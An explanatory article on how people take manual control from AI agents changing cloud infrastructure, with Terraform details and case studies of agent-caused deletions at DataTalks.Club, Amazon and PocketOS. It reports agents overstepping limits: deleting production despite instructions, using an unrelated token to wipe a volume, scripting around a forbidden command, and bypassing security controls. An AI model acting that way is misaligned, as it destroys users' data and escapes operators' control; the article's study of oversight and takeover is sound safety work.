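# Taking back manual control of infrastructure changes run by AI agents

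## What a person must take over from an AI agent that is changing infrastructure

Infrastructure is the servers, databases and networks that software runs on, and the settings that connect them. Most companies now rent much of it from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Engineers constantly add servers, enlarge databases, release new versions of programs and repair whatever breaks. Some now give this work to AI agents, which are language models that plan a task and carry out the steps themselves, using tools such as command lines and cloud interfaces.

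A person sometimes has to step in partway through an agent's work because the agent has made a mistake or nobody can tell what it is doing anymore. In a takeover, a person assumes the sole right to change a system that an agent or other automation was changing. The right is exclusive because two parties who both write to a system can undo each other's repairs. Handback is the return of that right afterwards.

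### How infrastructure changes

Cloud providers accept instructions through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of commands that programs send over the network to create, read, change or delete resources such as servers. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares this layer to the system calls of an operating system, because whatever a customer wants done must end up as API calls. Few engineers write those calls by hand. They click through a web portal, type commands in a terminal, write a program with the provider's software library, or describe the result they want in a file and let a tool work out the calls.

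Engineers call the file-based method infrastructure as code, and Terraform is its leading tool. The file might declare three servers behind a firewall. The tool compares the file with what exists and issues the calls needed to make the infrastructure match. Terraform does this when someone runs it. Other tools repeat the comparison continuously, in a reconciliation loop, and remove any differences they find, including changes an engineer has just made on purpose.

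All these routes lead into the control plane, the systems through which people and programs create, change and delete infrastructure. The data plane does the work that users notice. In AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, updating a network configuration belongs to the control plane, while a running server or a database lookup belongs to the data plane. According to AWS, the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. A service can therefore look healthy to its users while a harmful change is in progress in the control plane.

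Operations teams began automating repairs long before language models. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) divides the history of cloud network operations into five generations. In the first, engineers logged in to devices and fixed them by hand. In the second, they wrote runbooks (procedures for known faults) and turned many into scripts, but still chose when to run them. The third introduced automatic remediation, in which rules trigger a script whenever a condition holds, so a program can restart a failing server without a person deciding to do so. In the fourth, AI systems recommended repairs for people to approve. In the fifth and newest, agents diagnose and act within preset limits without approval for each action, while engineers audit their work and set policy.

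The important difference for a takeover is how involved the person was beforehand. Someone who runs scripts by hand is already controlling the changes, while an auditor may not have seen the incident at all. Older layers of automation also stay in place. The operation that Malik describes had 847 runbooks, about 60% of them partly automated, before it moved to agents. An agent may run a script, edit a configuration file and call an API within a few minutes, while older rules continue to trigger.

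### A change that stops halfway

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its order service to a new database. The plan has five steps.

1. Create the new database.
2. Copy the existing orders into it.
3. Change the order service's settings so that it reads and writes in the new database.
4. Copy across the orders that customers placed after the copying began and before the switch.
5. Delete the old database.

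An engineer stops the agent after step three. The shop works, new orders arrive in the new database, and the dashboards show nothing wrong. But neither database is complete, because only the old one has the orders from the gap, perhaps twenty minutes' worth, and only the new one has everything since the switch. This is a partial change, meaning a change of several steps that stopped after some of them had taken effect.

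Suppose a colleague who does not know the plan takes over. The obvious rollback, pointing the service at the old database again, would hide every order since the switch. Deleting the old database, which looks like an expensive leftover, would destroy the orders from the gap. Waiting is also dangerous, because some customers cannot find their orders, and if the declared configuration still names the old database, the next run of the tool may perform the bad rollback by itself. The colleague should carry out step four before anything else, but that step is recorded only in the agent's plan. No portal or log lists it, because it has not happened yet.

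Ordinary maintenance often follows this pattern. Yang and colleagues asked early prototype agents to convert a virtual machine (a rented share of a physical server) to a cheaper type, which meant saving an image of the machine, deleting the machine and building a new one from the image. Agents that worked through the portal, the command line or the software library had to manage each step themselves, and they failed to save the image. An agent that stops at that point leaves the old machine intact, but one that goes on to delete it has no image to rebuild from.

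### Authority, state and understanding

The colleague in the example needs three things from the agent: authority, state and understanding. Authority determines who may write to the system. State is what the agent has already done. Understanding means knowing why the agent did it and what it was about to do next.

Teams that pass incidents from one person to another already handle these separately. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes keeping a living incident document as the commander's most important responsibility, and covers the live handoff separately. Mozilla's *Handoffs and Incident Response* advises engineers at the end of their day to find a named new owner and spell out what they have done and what remains. In its example of missing understanding, Bob wrongly believes he has the full context and agrees to proceed without asking Alice, so the team may ship a build with problems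 she could have pointed out.

Stopping the agent transfers at most its authority over the changes, and often only part of it. A cloud provider that has accepted a long copying job will finish it even if the agent has stopped. Engineers call this an in-flight action. The agent may also start again. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a setup in which the company's model, Claude, responds to messages in incident channels and to schedules, and a lead agent starts several subagents. Those subagents investigate but do not make repairs. However, an agent with the same design and write access could resume at the next alert after someone had closed its session.

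How easily a person can block an agent's access also depends on whose credentials it uses. Anthropic's on-call agent has its own service account, which an administrator could presumably disable without affecting anyone else. A separate agent, which gradually releases new features, uses the permissions of the engineer who built it, so blocking that identity in an emergency would also lock out the engineer.

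State is easier to recover because most of it sits in the cloud, where a person can inspect it, but this takes time. Yang and colleagues found that agents working through commands or the software library needed extra queries to learn the current state before an update, and that these steps led to more errors. A person taking over has to run the same queries under pressure. Tools' records can also be incomplete. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which will not include a database that an agent created from the command line. Even with a perfect inventory, the shop's engineer would learn only that two databases exist, not that each lacks some of the other's orders or that the agent had planned for this.

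Understanding is the hardest to transfer. A person can ask the agent for its reasons, if it is still available, but the answer may be wrong. Palcuie gives an example in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk about reliability work at Anthropic. The servers that run Claude keep a cache of intermediate results. When the cache fails, they have to process many prompts again, so requests roughly double just as errors appear. When shown a graph of this, Claude diagnosed a capacity shortage every time and advised adding servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times, and expected a new colleague to accept its diagnosis immediately.

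Models have improved a great deal since March, but *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Cognition's October announcement of an operations agent, says that agents investigating production systems still stop at the first plausible cause. Devin Oncall runs a second agent alongside the main one to challenge its reasoning. Whoever takes over should therefore ask for the agent's evidence and remaining plan separately from its conclusion.

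### How far agents already respond first

Most businesses still have a person review an agent's critical decisions before it acts, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), a report from 1 December. *AI in observability in 2026* (Grafana Labs, 2026) surveyed more than 1,300 people who monitor software systems and found them more sceptical of letting AI act by itself than of any other use. 15% were sceptical of autonomous action, against 4 to 5% for uses such as spotting anomalies, though 77% saw some value in autonomous action. The answers date from October 2025 to January 2026, and attitudes have probably changed since.

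Some teams already let agents respond to incidents first. For several months, Claude has been the first responder when Anthropic's systems for building, testing and releasing code break down. Its fixes are most often pull requests, which are proposed code changes that an engineer reviews and merges. Rachleff and colleagues report that their agent handles thousands of production alerts a day, and that at one customer, Reducto, it often repairs medium-severity problems before paging anyone. On 2 December, Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, described a NeuBird product that makes an agent the incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgment. These are largely sellers' accounts of their own products, so they show what companies now offer and what some customers accept, but they give much less evidence of how often the agents go wrong.

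"First responder" also covers very different amounts of power. In *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a November episode of the DevOps Paradox podcast, host Darin Pope describes five levels of increasing sophistication: alerting a person, restarting or rolling back on a known pattern, investigating and reporting a probable cause, proposing a code fix for approval, and fixing and releasing without human involvement. More sophisticated agents do not always create a greater need for a takeover. Simple automation that restarts a service on a known pattern changes the system without asking, while an agent that investigates and proposes a fix leaves the system as it was. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. can decline a pull request, but may have to sort out a partial change if the agent is already on its third attempted repair.

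Pope doubts that the top rung is possible within the next few years. Malik reports, however, that agents repairing networks already resolve incidents in 47 categories without approval for each action. Pope's guest Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, would put an agent on call today but would not have six months earlier. In his own setup, though, the agent pages a person to review and merge its fix.

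### Should the agent respond first?

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, makes the strongest case for giving agents more of the on-call work. Tane argues that alert thresholds, runbooks and on-call rotations exist because human attention is scarce. Teams ignore weak signals because investigating each one would mean waking somebody. Agents can investigate without taking up that attention, so Tane wants them to watch everything, fix what they can, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Engineers would then judge proposed fixes instead of digging through logs. Tane is building a company on this premise, and thinks most teams will refuse to work this way because they don't trust the agents, much as they once distrusted agents that wrote code.

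Hochstein (2026) replied a day later, in August, in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, but is concerned about the ones they cannot. A controller that can handle many different situations must itself be complex, which makes its behaviour hard for people to predict. Hochstein points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security controls in pursuit of their goals, something no reasonable colleague would do. Hochstein expects an outage in which agents attempt a repair, make matters worse and try again before people step in. Those people must then understand both a fault that was too hard for the agents and everything the agents have done to it, and they may have to counteract changes the agents are still making.

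The disagreement is about whether an agent can recognise the limits of its competence before it acts. In Tane's scheme, the agent pages someone if it cannot fix the problem, and otherwise delivers the fix as automation or a pull request. Hochstein's scenario is unlikely with pull requests, because a person sees the change before it takes effect, but it can easily arise with automation. A paging tool is weak protection there, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to use it. Claude mistook Palcuie's broken cache for an ordinary shortage of servers. An agent that made this mistake with permission to act would have added servers and seen nothing novel to report.

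Hochstein offers a forecast, and Tane may well be right about the great majority of alerts. But a team can accept Tane's case for agents that investigate everything and still not let them make changes. Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs takes roughly this position in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), a Q&A on incident response. Long favours read-only access during incidents, arguing that write access powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. Repairs are then slower, because a person must make each one.

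Paging people only for novel problems may also leave them unprepared to take control. Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which covers automation in industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking control when the automation fails. The operator then loses the practice those tasks require, because manual skill fades without use and knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through acting on it and seeing the result. Yet an operator usually takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up, but someone who must act at once doesn't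 have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

Palcuie has the same worry about AI agents and admits having no answer. An engineer who approves a rollback that Claude suggested may learn little from it, and junior engineers who never handle easy incidents may be badly prepared for one that the model cannot fix.

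## A cancelled Terraform run that ended in a deleted production database

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev saw an AI agent building cloud resources that already existed, and cancelled the run. He caught that mistake in time, but within about an hour the same agent had deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, the online teaching community he founded. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is Grigorev's step-by-step account of the evening, and he added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

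### Plan, apply, destroy and the state file

Terraform users mostly work with three commands. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with what exists and lists the changes it would make. `terraform apply` makes those changes, but first shows its plan and waits for approval unless the user adds `-auto-approve`, according to *terraform apply command* by HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform. `terraform destroy` deletes everything the project manages. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes it as another name for `terraform apply` in destroy mode, and `terraform plan -destroy` previews the result without deleting anything.

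The state file, Terraform's list of the resources it manages, links each resource in the configuration to the real object that Terraform created for it. HashiCorp's *State* calls storing these links the file's primary purpose. Before planning, Terraform reads the current condition of the listed objects from the cloud provider, but it does not search the account for other objects. With an empty state file, a plan therefore proposes to create everything in the configuration, even if identical resources are already running. The destroy command removes what the state file lists and, as a HashiCorp tutorial explains, leaves alone anything the project does not manage.

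Terraform stores its state file in the working folder on the user's computer by default. HashiCorp recommends shared remote storage instead, partly because a local file is easy to lose. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, had his state file on his old laptop but believed it was in S3, AWS's file storage.

### The evening of 26 February

Grigorev was moving a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised him to give the site its own Terraform project. He overruled the agent and added the site to the course platform's project so the two could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. From then on, one state file covered both sites.

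At about 10 p.m., on a new laptop, he let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` in a mode that doesn't ask for permission. The plan listed about a hundred new resources, where he expected five or six. The agent was already applying the plan when he noticed the number. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. The agent explained that Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. He cancelled the apply, but it had already created some duplicate resources.

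Grigorev asked the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new and which belonged to production. He told Rootly that he had explicitly instructed it to leave production alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Neither account describes him checking a list.

Meanwhile Grigorev zipped the Terraform folder containing the real state file on the old laptop, copied it across and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The cleanup had not finished, though he thought it had. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the archive into its working folder and replaced the new state file with the production one.

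The agent then stopped deleting the remaining duplicates one at a time and proposed `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let the agent run it. When he next looked at the course site, it was down. The command had deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers, the cluster that ran the application and the server he used to reach everything else.

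He did not panic at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But the backups had disappeared too. AWS's event log listed the latest one, and clicking on it opened nothing. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, whoever deletes a database chooses whether to keep its automated backups. If they don't, AWS deletes the backups in the same region along with the database. Manual snapshots and copies in other regions survive. Terraform deletes the automated backups unless the user changes the setting. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* proposed reversing that default in the company's own tooling, in case Terraform ever deleted a database by accident.

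Around midnight Grigorev asked AWS for help. He had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and an engineer replied within 40 minutes. AWS could see a snapshot that he could not. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, the engineer passed the case to an internal team. While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers with Terraform, which went fairly quickly. About 24 hours after the deletion, AWS made the snapshot visible in his account and he restored the database from it. The table of students' answers had 1,943,200 rows.

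Grigorev could not have counted on this recovery. AWS tells customers that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days after a deletion, but *DeleteDBInstance*, AWS's reference page for the underlying command, states that automated backups can't be recovered. In a discussion of the incident on the forum Hacker News, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a commenter who had worked at AWS for years called Grigorev extremely lucky and said they had almost never seen AWS recover data that a customer had deleted.

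### What cancelling a run does

In the HashiCorp forum thread *Cancel "terraform apply"gracefully to immediately do a "terraform destroy*, a user named luiz.laranjeira asked how to stop an apply partway and then destroy what it had built, which is almost exactly what Grigorev was attempting. A Terraform developer who posts as apparentlymart replied that the outcome depends on how many times the user interrupts the apply.

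After one interrupt, usually Ctrl+C, Terraform starts no new steps. It signals its providers, the plugins that turn its steps into calls to a particular cloud, to cancel their current work, and then waits for them. They usually can't cancel. In another thread, *Provisioning Terraform via ssh can result in corrupted files*, apparentlymart explained that most cloud APIs have no way to withdraw a request, and that cutting the connection leaves it unclear whether the change went through. Providers therefore tend to let the request finish so that Terraform can record the result. The wait can be long. In *Stop operation / graceful shutdown is not working as expected*, a user interrupted Terraform an hour and 24 minutes into creating a cluster, and the creation carried on.

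Waiting for Terraform to stop leaves an accurate record of a partial change. In *How do I get interrupt execution results and then resume apply*, carrymec asked whether an interrupted run could continue later, and apparentlymart answered that the next plan should pick up from the saved state. If the interrupt arrives while Terraform is creating the third of five resources, Terraform finishes the third, records all three and stops. The next run keeps those three and creates the other two. Some research systems now attempt to roll back partial changes automatically, but HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* states that Terraform never does, so somebody has to decide what to do with the resources already changed.

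A second interrupt makes Terraform exit immediately and leaves the state file as it was, though requests already sent may still succeed. In *Control+C interrupts while performing terraform apply, how to recover*, a user described pressing Ctrl+C twice while Terraform was creating the last of five resources. Google Cloud still created the resource, but Terraform never recorded it in the state file, which made it what engineers call an orphaned resource. Later applies tried to create it again and hung for 30 to 40 minutes before failing because it already existed, and `terraform destroy` did not delete it.

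The rule for a person at a terminal is to press Ctrl+C once and wait. Someone supervising an agent usually presses stop in the agent's own interface, and what reaches Terraform then depends on the software in between. Szypowicz, in *Terraform under AzureCLI@2 never sees your cancel*, measured this in Azure Pipelines, a Microsoft service that runs ordinary scripted automation. In one type of job, the cancel button sent the script an interrupt within about 10 milliseconds. In another, the script received no interrupt and died within a few hundred milliseconds. Even in the first type, the default settings send a stronger signal after 7.5 seconds and kill the process 2.5 seconds later. Ten seconds is rarely enough; in HashiCorp's published example run, three small servers took between 33 and 53 seconds to create.

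An apply can also keep running after the agent's session ends if it was started with `nohup`, a Unix tool that keeps a command running after its terminal window closes. Grigorev does not say how his cancellation reached Terraform, and without knowing that, nobody could be sure the new state file listed every duplicate.

### Locks

According to HashiCorp's *State Locking*, Terraform also locks the state during every operation that could write to it, if the storage supports locks. A second run that cannot get the lock stops. Terraform releases the lock when it exits normally. After an abrupt stop, the lock may remain and block all later runs. The user can then remove it with `terraform force-unlock` and the lock's ID.

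Forcing the lock open is risky because the run that holds it may still be going. HashiCorp warns that this could lead to "multiple writers". If an agent's apply is still creating servers in the background when an engineer breaks the lock and starts another apply, both runs add entries to the same starting record. Whichever saves last can erase the other's entries and orphan the servers they list.

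Removing a lock after its run has ended is safer, but it doesn't repair anything. A run that ended too abruptly to release its lock probably also failed to save its last results. The experienced users in both forum threads therefore advise checking that no other Terraform process is running, then comparing the state file with the actual infrastructure. They also warn against clearing stuck locks automatically.

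The lock is also much narrower than the exclusive right a takeover requires. It blocks other Terraform runs, but anyone with AWS credentials can still delete resources through the command line, as Claude Code was doing. It also doesn't prevent a program from unpacking an archive over a local state file.

### One command, two state files

An invented example shows what the swapped file did. Production has 40 resources, all listed in the state file on the old laptop. The new laptop has no state file, so an apply there starts building a second copy of everything. Someone cancels it with a single interrupt after it has created 15 duplicates. The account now contains 55 resources, but the new state file lists only the 15 duplicates.

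| State file in the working folder | What `terraform destroy` removes | What keeps running | Orphaned resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| New file, listing 15 | The 15 duplicates | All 40 production resources | None, once the old file is back in place |
| Old file, listing 40 | All 40 production resources | The 15 duplicates | The 15 duplicates |

With the new file in place, destroy would have removed exactly what Grigorev wanted to remove, and more reliably than an agent picking out duplicates through the command line. So the agent's reasoning was correct for the file that had been there a few minutes earlier. With the old file, the same command deletes everything of value and leaves the duplicates in place. Because the archive overwrote the only list of those duplicates, they go on costing money until someone finds them by hand.

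How a run is stopped also matters. If a second interrupt had cut off the last two entries, the new file would list only 13 of the 15 duplicates, and even the correct destroy would leave the other two in place.

Terraform has a safeguard against mixing up state files, but it did not apply here. Terraform gives each new state a unique identifier, called its lineage, and a serial number that increases with later versions. In coolbreeze's *Importance of 'lineage' in Terraform state file*, apparentlymart explained that the lineage once caught people who were about to overwrite production's state with a test environment's. The check still works for anyone who replaces a state file through Terraform. According to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*, Terraform refuses a file whose lineage differs from that of the existing state, unless the user forces it. The state that Terraform started from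 nothing on the new laptop would have had its own lineage, so pushing the old file should have failed, but unzipping an archive skips the check.

### Why the caught mistake became a disaster

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, says the root cause was a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion. The destroy command could reach the production database only after the missing production state file was back, because until then the database wasn't in the state Terraform was using.

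The cancellation was therefore sound. When Grigorev stopped the apply, the course platform was running, its data was intact, and the run had only created some unnecessary resources. He also had time to think, unlike people whose agents have deleted systems in seconds.

But he had stopped only the run. The agent still had its access and could still act without asking, and its next task was to delete resources in the account that held production. While it was deleting them, he added a second state file to its working folder. He and the agent were now both changing the same project, and each change made sense only if the other had changed nothing. One Hacker News commenter wrote that the moment to stop using Claude was right after the first error. Much of that thread is unkind, but the commenter seems to me to be right about the timing.

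Grigorev instead names three causes: he relied too much on the agent to run Terraform, he trusted backups he had never fully tested, and the database was too easy to delete.

The last two determine how much a wrong command can destroy. AWS refuses to delete a database that has deletion protection switched on. It switches protection on by default for databases created through its web console, but Terraform leaves it off, according to a copy of the provider's documentation that OpenFabr hosts. With protection on, the data would have survived, though the course site would probably still have gone down because the servers and load balancers had no protection. An independent backup would have spared him the wait for AWS. Neither measure would have stopped the agent from running `destroy` with the wrong file.

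Over-reliance comes closer to explaining the deletion, and Grigorev has a good argument for it. He told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state into the working folder and then run destroy, because he knows exactly what that does. But he had also relied on the agent for the original apply, and he caught the problem that time. He saw the destroy command too, and accepted it because he had the wrong list in mind. He would probably have approved it if asked. He needed an up-to-date picture of the project, but he had left the work that would have given him one to the agent.

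His explanation is still the better guide to preventing data loss in general, since people also lose databases this way without agents. *accidentally destroyed prod rds via mis configured terraform*, a plea for help on AWS's question site, mentions no agent. It describes several environments that shared one state file and deployment scripts that all approved Terraform plans automatically. Grigorev's earliest decision of the evening, not to follow Claude's advice to keep the two sites in separate projects, also matters. If he had separated them, there would have been no reason to involve the course platform's state file in cleaning up the new site.

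Grigorev does not blame Claude, but the agent bears some responsibility. It had instructions to leave production alone, and it had unpacked the production state file itself. A preview would have shown it what `terraform destroy` was about to remove.

### Taking over before the first deletion

Grigorev could have left the duplicates until the morning, because production was healthy and the duplicates only cost money. By contrast, waiting was dangerous in the online shop's half-finished database move because customers' orders were missing.

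To take over carefully, Grigorev would first have frozen all writes. He would have let Terraform exit after one interrupt, checked that no other Terraform process was running, and then ended the agent's session or withdrawn its AWS credentials. Claude Code can also ask before it acts, as Nolan notes, but the agent is still the one doing the work. Grigorev would also have had to pause the pipeline that released new code to his development environment whenever he pushed it to GitHub. Before touching anything else, he should have made a safe copy of the new state file, because it was his best list of the duplicates.

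The next step is an inventory that compares three lists: the resources in the old state file, those in the new one, and those that AWS reports. In the example they contain 40, 15 and 55 entries, so everything is accounted for. If AWS reported 57, two resources would be in neither state file. They might have been created by requests that finished after an abrupt stop, or built by hand by a colleague last year, so nobody should delete them just because they are unfamiliar. Creation times help distinguish these cases. Matching resources by AWS identifier is safer than matching by name, because the duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals and may have the same names.

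`terraform state list` prints the entries in a state file, but they are worth checking against AWS. HashiCorp says that Terraform's command for displaying the state does not refresh it first, so a resource deleted outside Terraform still appears. An agent could do most of this comparison with read-only access.

The records then need reconciling. The old state file belongs with the production configuration, and the new one belongs in a separate folder, used only to remove the duplicates. The two should not be merged, because HashiCorp requires each resource in the configuration to correspond to exactly one real object, and many would then have two. An orphan can be deleted by hand or added to a state file with `terraform import`. `terraform state rm` removes a resource from the state file without deleting the resource itself. Running apply again to see whether the problem goes away can make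 matters worse. If Terraform failed to save its state after an apply, another apply would create a "forked state" and make recovery harder, according to the error message reproduced in HashiCorp's *Recover Terraform State From Failed Apply Run*.

The person should run new plans only after that, one in each folder. In the production folder, an ordinary plan should propose the five or six resources for the new website and no deletions. In the other folder, `terraform plan -destroy` should propose 15 deletions, and none of the identifiers should appear on the production list. The person can save that second plan and apply the saved copy. HashiCorp explains that Terraform then makes only the changes in the plan, so production resources could not be added to the deletions later.

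With the wrong state file, the preview would have shown 40 deletions. HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* shows that a user at this point normally sees a count of the resources to destroy, the words "There is no undo", and a request to type yes. Grigorev had already caught one mistake that evening because a number was far too high, so he might well have caught this one the same way.

### What Grigorev changed

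Grigorev began adding safeguards while he was still waiting for AWS. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. They can help prepare a plan, but he reviews it and runs every destructive command himself. He moved the state file to S3 so a new laptop uses the same record as the old one.

He switched on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS. He acknowledges that anyone with command-line access can switch it off, but deleting the database by mistake now takes two steps instead of one. He also set up backups in S3 that do not depend on the database or Terraform, and he keeps earlier versions in case something deletes the backups.

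Every night at about 3 a.m., an automated job now restores the latest backup into a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that the database works. The job then stops the new database and deletes the previous day's copy. This tests Grigorev's backups and gives him a recent copy of production that he could start in an emergency.

By the time he spoke to Rootly, he had also given the new website its own Terraform project, as Claude had originally advised. He no longer has much faith in blocking individual commands. He had read about a coding agent that, when forbidden to use a particular delete command, wrote a Python script to do the same thing. He thinks an agent should have no route to production at all, and that a larger team should put development and production in separate AWS accounts. He decided this was too much work for a project he runs alone,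 and kept both in one account.

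## Two AI agents that deleted systems before anyone could stop them

Grigorev had up to an hour between catching his agent's first mistake and losing his database. In April 2026, another company's AI agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. An AI agent played a part in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon in December 2025, but the public accounts leave out how much of that time people had to prevent the damage.

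### Kiro and the cost-reporting outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS service that shows customers what they spend, stopped working in part of mainland China. Rosner-Uddin reported in the Financial Times (*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, 2026) that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions. The engineers also made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

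Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It called the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and said that no customer had asked about it. According to Amazon's statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the interruption was in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

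These accounts are mostly consistent. The misconfigured role explains why a deletion could succeed, and Amazon is right that a person or a script could have used the same role. But the role doesn't explain the decision to delete, which the newspaper's sources attribute to Kiro. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied this.

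Amazon's wording about AI changed in another case. In March, Fortune (2026) described internal documents that first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, that reference was removed before the meeting the documents were prepared for. This is a reason to read Amazon's public statements carefully, but it doesn't establish what happened in December.

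Neither side discloses when the deletion began, when an engineer noticed, whether anyone tried to stop Kiro, or who rebuilt the environment. The agent may have spent the 13 hours slowly rebuilding it, or people may have spent them working out what was missing and repairing it. The right time to take over depends on these details. Stopping Kiro before the deletion would have prevented the outage, but stopping it between the deletion and the rebuild would have left the change incomplete and the service down, and engineers would have had to recreate the environment themselves.

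Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A reviewer sees a change before it starts, so this protection does not depend on anyone interrupting the change in time.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the widely used coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what the agent did.

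The agent found a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, a secret string that lets a program use an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single API call that identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Nine seconds later, the volume's production data was gone, along with the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

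When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. The record of the commands is better evidence of what happened than this answer, which Crane calls a confession.

On Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls this a 30-hour outage, but reports that PocketOS relied on the old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days.

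The technical repair was much faster. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. Crane had posted publicly to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion. Reaching someone who could get the backups restored therefore seems to have taken most of the two days.

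In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and disputes two of Crane's points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab also writes that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, but Railway could still recover the data.

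Eleven days before Crane lost a volume, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported on Railway's support forum, in *Postgress volume lost*, deleting the wrong volume through the same API call. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the call deleted data immediately and permanently. Deletions through Railway's web dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, and the owner could cancel them until then.

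### The takeover window

The takeover window is the time between the first visible sign of a harmful action and the moment it can no longer be prevented. A person can prevent the harm only if three delays fit inside it:

time to notice + time to decide + time to revoke < takeover window

An engineer already watching the PocketOS agent's terminal might have needed twelve seconds to respond: four to spot the call among the other output, five to realise it was wrong, and three to press stop. The stop itself also takes time, up to ten seconds by default in Azure Pipelines. Crane messaged Railway within ten minutes, which was quick by human standards, but ten minutes is more than sixty times as long as the deletion took.

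The time available to stop the deletion was probably less than nine seconds. Railway's API carried out deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them, so a stop sent after the call had arrived might have had no effect. There was an earlier warning sign when the agent, while working on a staging problem, opened an unrelated file and took a token from it. Someone who recognised that sign would have had longer to intervene, but coding agents open many files, and few of those actions look alarming. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how harm can build up through small steps that each seem sensible, and recommends triggers based on patterns across those steps.

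Software can act within nine seconds if someone has already specified what to block. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, puts enforcement time at under a millisecond for network controls and tens of milliseconds for identity systems. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), NVIDIA says that its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Defining that boundary is the hard part, because a harmful request can look routine. The PocketOS agent sent a valid token to the company's usual cloud provider, so a rule against unfamiliar destinations would not have blocked the request.

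People have a better chance of limiting damage when it builds up over time. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 34,000. PocketOS lost everything in one operation, so a slightly faster response would not have saved any of the database.

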